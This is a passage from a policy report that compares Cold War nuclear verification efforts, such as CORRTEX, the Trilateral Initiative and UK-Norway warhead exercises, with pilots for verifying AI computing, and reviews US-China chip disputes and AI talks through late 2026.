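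CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. The administration expected the estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield. But near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

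Soviet objections covered both concerns that a verification tool has to address. As an inspector, the Soviet Union doubted that it could trust what the United States told it about the rock and the position of the bomb, and false information could distort the measurement. As a host, it feared that working so close to a bomb would let Americans spy on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Moscow preferred seismic measurements.

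On 9 December 1987, at the Washington summit, the American and Soviet governments agreed to test both methods on real explosions. They signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May. The Americans set off a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets set one off at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Specialists from both countries measured each explosion.

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. Press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine put the CORRTEX readings at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, and that the United States had therefore kept the treaty. If 140 was right, the CORRTEX readings were 11–16% too high, well within the method's stated error. One explosion at each site could not show which method was generally more accurate.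 After the second test, the White House still said that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness and should allow the Soviet Union to accept it (Reagan Library, 1988).

The new verification protocols, which the two presidents signed in June 1990, allowed both on-site measurement and seismic monitoring for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the United States never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the treaty, although it had spent years negotiating for the right to do so.

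Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, said the two sides had built trust step by step. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes both men and traces later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories back to these tests.

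Other countries got much less information. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of the joint test at Semipalatinsk and of five past tests. Van der Vink and Paine write that the United States refused to publish these figures even though the Soviet Union had agreed to it. Seismologists in other countries could have used the figures to check their own methods, but had to rely on yields that a Soviet journal published in 1989. In a joint programme, either rival may be able to keep the results from everyone else.

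Van der Vink and Paine also accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of using the research to delay a full test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole beside a declared explosion, so it can't detect a secret one. Work on it took time away from the seismic network that a full ban would need. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for NRDC, which had run the competing project. But Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior job in Reagan's Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limits as virtues for the reason Van der Vink and Paine give. A government that doesn't want limits on AI could likewise agree to years of joint tests on tools that suit only a weak rule.

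Export controls had stopped an earlier attempt at sharing. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. By the time the Soviets accepted a few months later, the United States had restricted technology exports in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and decided it could not supply the equipment. Export controls could also block a joint AI test that put advanced American chips in a Chinese laboratory.

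### A plutonium detector with a yes-or-no answer

In September 1996, Mikhailov, then Russia's minister of atomic energy, launched the Trilateral Initiative with the US energy secretary and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Russia and the United States wanted a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in a secret form. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that ordinary IAEA inspections were unsuitable because the detailed measurements inspectors normally take could reveal how the weapons worked.

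Engineers from the three parties worked on an "information barrier", a sealed system that measures an object but shows the inspector only whether it passes. Their main design counted neutrons to estimate the mass of plutonium and measured gamma rays to identify which isotopes were present. Computers inside the barrier compared the results with agreed limits and turned on a light to show pass or fail. The inspectors had to be able to test the system on unclassified samples, which might be very different from the objects it would later measure. A tap that reports only whether a data centre is training a model would have the same problem if inspectors could test it only on harmless workloads.

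Joint visits to three American nuclear sites began less than two months after the launch. After four years of meetings, the specialists had provisionally agreed on the technical requirements for the new device. They also drafted a model legal agreement between the IAEA and a nuclear-armed state and looked at ways to pay for the inspections. In 2000 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for the Initiative to be completed and put into effect.

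By then both countries were changing leaders. According to Shea, the incoming administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Shea ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative, so he had reason to blame politicians instead of the technical work, though he acknowledges that some issues were unresolved. The Initiative ended in 2002. Scientists finished a prototype of the detector and demonstrated it in 2009, while Britain and Norway developed their own information barrier. Neither the United States nor Russia has placed plutonium under the system. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be the basis for a future deal.

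### How long sharing takes

Dates for the five efforts are below. "Start" is when the parties proposed or agreed to work together.

| Effort | Start | First joint test | Agreement | Entry into force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | June 1946 | None | None | None | Rivals built separate bombs |
| Group of Scientific Experts | July 1976 | 1984 | Comprehensive test ban, September 1996 | Not yet | Monitoring network works without the treaty in force |
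| NRDC and Soviet Academy | May 1986 | July 1986 | None between governments | None | Three stations near the Soviet test site |
| Joint Verification Experiment | December 1987 | August 1988 | Protocols, June 1990 | December 1990 | Soviet testing had already ended |
| Trilateral Initiative | September 1996 | Prototype shown in 2009 | Draft only | None | Neither country used it |

The time to a first test ranged from six weeks to about thirteen years, so it is hard to say that shared research is slow in general. The two quick efforts used existing instruments. NRDC borrowed most of its first seismographs from an American university institute, and CORRTEX was an American tool that had already been used in several Nevada tests. The Trilateral Initiative had to invent a device that would satisfy two weapons establishments and an international inspectorate. The Group had many more members and no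 deadline.

Some of the efforts also look faster than they were because of where the count starts. The Joint Verification Experiment took eight months to reach its first explosion, but that was five years after the Reagan administration began promoting on-site measurement in 1983, and fourteen years after the treaty was signed in 1974. Most of that delay was political, and it would have slowed a national programme's tool just as much, because the tool could not be used on site until the other side allowed it.

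National programmes are hard to compare with shared ones for the same reason. Project Vela installed about 120 seismograph stations in six years, less time than the Group took to reach its first test. But CargoScan, the American X-ray scanner, did not enter service until 22 months after its treaty took effect, partly because of a dispute with its Soviet hosts. Sharing research adds meetings, especially when the membership is large, but some of them replace arguments that a national programme would have had later.

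For AI, it matters whether governments want to build a tool together or test one. If engineers already have a working power meter, two governments could probably arrange a joint trial within months of deciding to. Many of the more ambitious tools exist only as designs, and a joint programme to build them could look more like the Trilateral Initiative.

### Warmer relations and ready tools

Only one of the five efforts led to an agreement that entered into force, and in that case the main agreement came before the joint research. The superpowers had signed the 150-kiloton limit fourteen years before they measured an explosion together. The research helped them ratify a treaty they said they were already keeping, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than persuading two governments to accept a new limit.

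Even this success may owe little to the research. The James Martin Center describes the experiment as a product of the thaw in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The governments agreed to it at the same summit where they signed the INF Treaty on missiles. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that after the testing moratorium failed to persuade Washington, Moscow mainly wanted to avoid offending the Americans, because it sought agreements to reduce strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe. On this account, the thaw produced both the experiment and the ratification.

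The explanation fits the Trilateral Initiative too. Cooperation began when relations were good and ended when new leaders lost interest, although the technical work was still progressing. The explanation fits the Group of Scientific Experts less well, because the Group kept meeting after détente collapsed and held its first test in 1984, before Gorbachev took office. NRDC's project also started while the US government was hostile to it. Shared research can therefore begin and continue for years without warm relations between governments. In these cases, agreements followed only after relations had improved.

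Defenders of early research can accept all of this and still argue that political openings are short, and that governments use them only if the tools are ready. The test-ban talks took about two years and eight months. The Group had needed eight years to reach its first test, so a new body starting in January 1994 at that pace would have held its first test in 2002. By then India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons and the US Senate had voted the treaty down. With a deadline and better computers, a new body would surely have moved faster, but it probably could not have designed and tried out a global system before the talks ended.

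The Group's system was still being developed when negotiations began in 1994. GSETT-3, which was set up to try new and revised ideas, started a year later. But negotiators already had a body of experts from many countries who had worked through two tests and most of their disagreements. Those experts may have mattered more than any particular piece of equipment.

The Trilateral Initiative began without a tested detector. It had political support for roughly four or five years, and the parties spent most of that time agreeing on what the detector should do. If a tested one had existed in 1996, the United States and Russia might have put some plutonium under IAEA monitoring before their leaders changed. They might still have refused, since opening secret stores to inspectors is a bigger step than building a device.

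This argument supports starting research early, but it doesn't show that governments must share it from the start. CORRTEX was ready in 1987 because American laboratories had developed it alone. Soviet specialists could judge it quickly because they understood shock-wave measurement, and Soviet scientists had presented papers on the method at a workshop in Moscow that February. A government without that expertise would have had little basis for accepting the tool after watching one explosion. For two technically strong rivals, national development followed by a joint test may be enough. The comprehensive test ban, by contrast, needed stations in dozens of countries, many of which had to learn how to run them. The Group had involved their experts in the work for years before anyone asked their governments to sign.

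## Exercises and pilots that test shared verification

Governments can practise verification before they have a treaty to verify. Britain and Norway began doing so in 2007. According to their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative*, no nuclear-armed state had attempted this kind of research with a non-nuclear one before. Larger groups of countries have since run their own exercises, and a few small pilots have begun to test equivalent tools for AI.

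### A detector with two lights

Britain and Norway wanted to find out how foreign inspectors could follow the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without learning how it was made. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build such weapons, and forbids the others from accepting help. Both governments faced scrutiny over whether their project might leak weapon secrets, according to *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant's (2019) critical history of British verification research.

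They built an information barrier, a simpler relative of the plutonium detector that came out of the Trilateral Initiative. It identifies a radioactive material by the characteristic energies of its gamma rays. The host puts a sealed container next to a germanium detector, which picks up the rays. An electronic unit records their energies, and its software compares them with those of the material the host has declared. A green light means the material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data, so the inspector learns only which light came on.

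An inspector can't tell from a coloured light whether a device is working or rigged, so the two governments considered joint design essential. Their engineers agreed on one design, and each country built a prototype, Britain's at its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The engineers used ordinary commercial parts and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module and then examine the parts closely. After the measurement, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the secret data.

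Like random selection of whole devices, swaps make cheating risky. Suppose the host rigs one of ten copies of a module, and the inspector installs one copy at random and takes the other nine apart. An inspector who can recognise a rigged module has a 90% chance of finding it. If the host rigs two, that inspector is sure to find at least one.

The first prototypes recognised only cobalt-60, a radioactive material that stood in for plutonium. A later version could confirm that a sample was weapons-grade plutonium by checking whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. It did not report the ratio itself, which a nuclear-armed state may regard as secret. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes tests on plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, watching. The engineers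 also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which would be easier to authenticate.

In 2016 the two governments put the barrier's designs, code and performance data online, where any government could study them. According to Plant, outside researchers have analysed the barrier, but it has not been central to later work. The two governments describe it as a research tool, and in 2015 they were still working out how to interpret a reading from an unknown object outside the laboratory.

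### Norway plays the nuclear power

In an exercise in June 2009, Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed country that had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear country that Torland had invited to follow the dismantling of one bomb. Swapping their real roles let each country see the other's problems and reduced the risk that a British expert would give away real secrets while playing the host.

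The bomb was a mock-up with a cobalt source inside. Torland's staff took the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes before they left the secure area. The inspectors checked rooms for hidden radioactive material, sealed them, and used the information barrier after each stage of dismantling. Each seal carried glitter set in glue. The random pattern is hard to copy, so comparing photographs would show if anyone had replaced the seal.

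By the end, Luvania's inspectors were highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, but they could not confirm that those objects had ever been an Odin bomb. Torland could have put a dummy with the right material into the first container, and the barrier would still have shown green. The participants called this the initialisation problem and left it unsolved. AI inspectors may face a similar problem. They can confirm that a declared model produced certain outputs by repeating a calculation, but they cannot confirm that the host declared the model it cares about most.

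The exercise also revealed more mundane problems. Seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors never found a satisfactory way to seal the vehicles. Torland had too few escorts, so inspectors had chances to take measurements unsupervised. A rehearsal lets a host discover such problems before a rival visits.

The exercise was a weaker test of the equipment. The barrier gave the right answer all four times, but a device that was wrong half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. The engineers had also tested both prototypes beforehand, which gave other evidence that they worked. A bigger limitation is that nobody authenticated or certified the inspection equipment during the exercise. The players assumed that both sides had already approved it, so they skipped the step at which a real inspector might have refused to trust a device supplied by the host.

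In December 2010 the countries played their real-life roles, with Norwegian inspectors visiting a British facility at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to wait for requests instead of offering help. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the weapon container was made. The Norwegians left with an incomplete understanding of the facility. They couldn't identify routes someone might use to divert material, or plan how to use the radiation detector.

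The same two friendly governments, using the same imaginary treaty, were highly confident after one exercise and confused after the next. The visits also had different purposes, but the hosts' instructions clearly affected the results. Norwegian participants told Plant that the second exercise convinced them that Britain's security concerns were genuine. A government that only reads another country's published designs has no similar way to find out whether that country's objections are excuses.

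### A dispute between close allies

The United States and Britain had worked together on verification since 2000, though they did not publicly acknowledge it for more than a decade. In 2010 and 2011 they ran an exercise at a British weapons plant, using a realistic mock warhead containing real fissile material. The two teams disagreed about who should control authentication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which summarises a review by two Los Alamos scientists.

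The monitoring team did not expect to have to explain why it accepted or rejected equipment. The host team expected an equal say, partly because a mistake in authentication could lead to a false finding against it. The monitors found the host's questions intrusive, and their refusals made the host doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate. The two teams came from close allies with ten years of joint work behind them and still did not foresee this disagreement, so the United States and China might well have a similar one over a network tap. It would be better for them to discover it while testing equipment on a rack than during an inspection of a working data centre.

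Plant thinks the Anglo-American programme achieved far more technically than the Norwegian one. Britain and the United States can legally exchange secret weapon information, whereas Britain and Norway had to use cobalt and imaginary countries in their early work. For the first few years, Britain and Norway learned more about each other than about technology. The participants still thought non-nuclear states would be vital to international acceptance of a verification system. That is plausible, but they were judging their own project, and the exercises did not measure whether other governments trusted the results more because Norway had taken part.

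### How trust affects a judgement

The exercises left the British and Norwegian teams wondering what "high confidence" meant when inspectors could see so little. They worked with King's College London on six simulations at a research reactor site in Norway between 2013 and 2015. The participants were students from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes the simulations as tightly controlled. Each student got lectures and a briefing on the treaty and its procedures, so that confusion about the rules would not affect the results.

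In the scenario, inspectors visited a dismantling plant after a break in the chain of custody, the record of where each item has been and who has had access to it. Inspectors and hosts had to discuss the cause of the break and negotiate whether to accept it. The researchers collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. They defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. Brunts (2020), in a review of the team's book, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, reports that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" in how the players judged what they couldn't see.

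Trust would matter even to a perfectly rational inspector. Suppose an honest host accidentally breaks the chain of custody in one inspection out of 20, while a cheat breaks it in one out of two. An inspector who initially put the chance of cheating at 2% would raise it to 17% after a break, and one who started at 20% would raise it to 71%. Friendly countries might therefore accept an explanation for the break and carry on, while rivals with the same evidence could abandon the agreement.

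The simulations can't show how large this effect would be between real rivals. The King's team left adversarial relationships and deliberate deception for later study. Russian students took part, but they did not have their government's secrets to protect or its intelligence reports to consult.

### More countries, fewer details

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Two years later they held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The exercise used the casings of retired British bombs and covered the period between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantling. Inspectors also had to deal with warheads that would stay in service, according to the partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018).

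*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a multilateral inspection body worked successfully within the game and that both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states contributed. Outsiders have less information about the Quad's work than about the Norwegian project. Plant complains that by late 2019 the Quad had given only general briefings and had published no detailed report. He also noticed that the group had originally promised a "model verification protocol" but by 2018 was offering only "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that Britain and the United States became less comfortable as the work came closer to a real commitment. This is a guess based on a change of wording, though it fits the lack of a report.

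The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) is much larger. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched it in 2015. Two years later it included more than 25 other countries and the European Union, according to Rioux-Lefebvre, Newman and Bieniawski (2017), in *Progress Under the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. Participants in one of its exercises concluded that many countries together should be able to monitor a warhead's dismantling, though IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* acknowledges that tough challenges remain. France and Germany also ran two exercises, known as NuDiVe, for the Partnership at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022.

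Three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, have taken part in the Partnership. Russia and China attended as observers in its first phase and then dropped out. Despite the wide membership, members have not had equal influence over the content. Plant writes that the Partnership's 14-step description of dismantling came largely from a British concept, and that the United States supplied most of the background research. Countries without weapons laboratories could question this material but had little of their own to replace it with.

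Britain held at least one technical exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory, in Mianyang in 2014. Almost nothing about it is public except the location, and Plant assumes there were no others. The exchange might have built some trust between the two laboratories, but other governments learned nothing from it.

### Rehearsals without a motive to cheat

None of the players in these exercises had a real weapon to hide. In 2009 hosts and inspectors became friendlier during the week, and they noticed several moments when Torland could have diverted material or fooled the inspectors. The report raises the question of whether a host would risk exploiting openings it could not predict. A government with a strong reason to cheat might spend months creating its own openings. *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* describes a turn-based inspection game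 that lets researchers try many scenarios quickly. This helps them explore a wider variety of tactics, but players lose very little if they are caught cheating.

Exercises can also become a substitute for disarmament. Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on this research, less than 0.1% of its planned spending on its nuclear weapons programme. Apart from the nuclear test ban treaty, Britain had joined no nuclear arms control agreement that would use the results. He thinks Britain did the research partly for domestic political reasons, since it helped Labour governments satisfy party members who disliked nuclear weapons. A government that takes part in an AI exercise may likewise want the diplomatic credit more than the verification tool.

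### Three pilots for AI

The AI pilots are smaller, and private organisations run much of the work. Amodo, the Sheffield firm, is building a recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method that distinguishes the small differences between honest runs of a model from signs that a different model was run. Amodo's description names no funder or partner government and gives no results. Success would show that the parts work together on one rack, but not that they would withstand an attack by a state that controls the building.

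Lucid Computing's testbed is closer to that kind of test. The red team mentioned earlier runs the tests on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster and publishes the results. Outsiders are therefore promised more than the Quad gave them. The red team is also trying to break the equipment, which nobody did in the 2009 exercise. Amodo does not identify the government that pays for the testbed. A rival government would still have to trust that the red team had tried hard enough and published everything it found.

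In the third pilot, the non-profit OpenMined worked with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They showed how organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from each of them without revealing that data to the others, as Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*. This is much like the information barrier, with jointly inspected code replacing the jointly designed detector. Such privacy is useful to inspectors as well as hosts, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons, for example, may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

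These methods depend on technologies such as confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps a computation private even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today and is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a determined attack by a power such as the United States or China. He does not say who funded the pilot. Its participants, a British government institute, an American company and a non-profit, had far less reason to deceive one another than rival states would.

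None of the three pilots has announced a Chinese participant, so they provide no direct evidence of whether a rival would accept the tools. Adding one could be easier than adding a rival to a warhead exercise was, because engineers can use a test rack and an openly published model. An American and a Chinese team could each try to hide a training run from the other's taps, which would give the hosts a reason to cheat that Torland's staff never had. If export controls kept the chips out of China, the teams could meet in a third country. Both teams would probably hold back their best attacks, though, so a tool that survived the exercise might still fail against either government later.

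## The conduct of governments on AI

None of the AI pilots has announced a Chinese participant, and China's government might distrust verification hardware designed in the United States. In 2025 it accused NVIDIA, the American company whose chips two of the pilots use, of hiding backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that NVIDIA designed to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. It also claimed that American AI experts had said NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

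NVIDIA denied the allegation. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that the company's chips had no such controls and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the NSA designed with a backdoor for the US government. He did not object to optional software that customers control.

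Reber's argument would also rule out some verification proposals. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose a secure processor controlled by a quorum, which to a host is close to a kill switch with several keyholders. The most important foreign host and the most important supplier have therefore both publicly objected to controls of this kind.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow a chip to be tracked by inspecting the facility, having the company attest to the chip's location, or having the chip respond to a "ping".

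A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a ping. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds can be at most 150*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The method also fails if someone extracts the key, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

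In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster's account is consistent with NVIDIA's denial that its chips have a tracking feature, since chips may lack a feature that the company is able to add. But a Chinese buyer also has to consider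 what a later law or firmware update might add.

Congress is now close to tightening controls on chip exports. In July 2026 it moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. One of the bills would ban sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

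### What the dispute means for verification hardware

China's allegation may have been sincere, or a way to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s, the best NVIDIA chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either distrust or industrial policy could explain the small number of orders, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Which motive it was may matter little for verification, since a regulator with either could refuse to certify an American tool.

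The dispute does the most damage to verification features inside American chips. If Congress requires location checks first, Chinese officials will have good reason to see any later compliance feature as another export control. The checks would enforce a rule that China never accepted, and China would get nothing in return. The Soviet Union, by contrast, accepted CargoScan under a treaty it had signed, and it had the right to examine the machine and have it removed. A power meter or network tap would not be associated with the H20 dispute, and Chinese engineers could build their own versions.

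Export controls also limit what a feature built into American chips could monitor. If China can't buy the most advanced American chips, it will fill more of its data centres with Chinese ones, which won't have the feature. So if the United States succeeds in using its position in the chip market to slow China down, it will have a harder time using that position to help monitor China's computing.

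A joint test using H200 chips still looks possible. Amodo is building its recomputation system on H200s, which the US government still allows into China case by case, so a Chinese laboratory could apply to buy the same chips and try to build a matching system. The ban on Blackwell-class chips, as Faisal describes it, would not prevent this.

American officials have similar suspicions about Chinese technology. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, mentions US restrictions on advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries that such reciprocal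 steps could undermine the official talks on AI.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, mainly because neither side had staffed them with people who had both technical knowledge of the most advanced models and authority over them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also saw the talks differently, Beijing as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations and Washington as a specialised channel for managing risk.

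AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Such a protocol would target third parties, so neither government would have to let the other check anything. China announced a new intergovernmental dialogue as an outcome of the summit, but Washington did not issue a matching statement at the time.

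On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later, and both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists the same two AI items, but uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". Neither AI passage mentions verification, inspection or joint research, and neither does the rest of the Chinese list.

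In November the US and Chinese governments moved closer on AI safety while their dispute over chips deepened. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

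In the official Chinese account of that meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by Yang and Wang (2026), Xi asks for more coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump includes super intelligence, along with energy and farm products, among the areas where the two countries should cooperate more. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account does not mention verification, joint research or a session of the AI dialogue.

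The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. The Chinese account has only the general statement about human control. If there is a military agreement, it would be very hard to verify with the tools described so far. Those tools check what a data centre is computing, and they would not show whether an officer had considered a decision or simply approved the system's recommendation.

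In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) thinks it more useful to judge the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which might reduce the risk of accidental escalation, than as arms control. She does not consider them arms control, as they have no verification or enforcement mechanism and would not restrain AI development in the United States or China or change the balance of power between them. Both governments see AI as central to their rivalry but also worry about its role in decisions on nuclear weapons. Lonergan finds some guidance in the Cold War record, though she expects today's politics and the nature of AI to create new difficulties and opportunities.

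The incident channel is a modest step even by that standard. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. But a channel has to work in a crisis, and in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on voluntary disclosure, so a government that receives no report can't tell whether an incident has occurred.

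The exchange on testing models would come closer to shared technical work. Bucknall and colleagues rate joint evaluations as riskier than joint verification research, so Washington and Beijing may have started with the harder subject. Exchanging best practices, however, can involve much less cooperation than testing models together. Evaluations are also more useful to each government at home, since both already want to know what their own companies' models can do, while neither needs a power meter that satisfies a foreign inspector until there is a limit to check.

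Distrust affects even this modest agenda. In July, Edelman said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua rested on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. China called the accusation groundless. Each side has also suspected that calls for caution are a trick. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described an American AI executive's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A government with such suspicions could also distrust a rival's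 offer to share verification research.

The two governments would also have trouble deciding who should do joint research. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models but can't control their release. China has several ministries and technical networks with a stake in the issue, but no agency with clear power to evaluate frontier risks. Xiao adds that Beijing has called for substantive technical engagement without publishing its own agenda, so much of the proposed agenda comes from the United States. A Chinese proposal to test a particular tool would be stronger evidence of interest than further statements about human control.

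### Secret testing at home

The US government has gone much further with its own companies than with China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. These arrangements provide access to models and specialist staff, and the published US–China texts provide neither.

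They are also voluntary and partly secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the test's classified threshold before releasing it. According to Asia Society, officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was secretly arranging further safety measures with companies. Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

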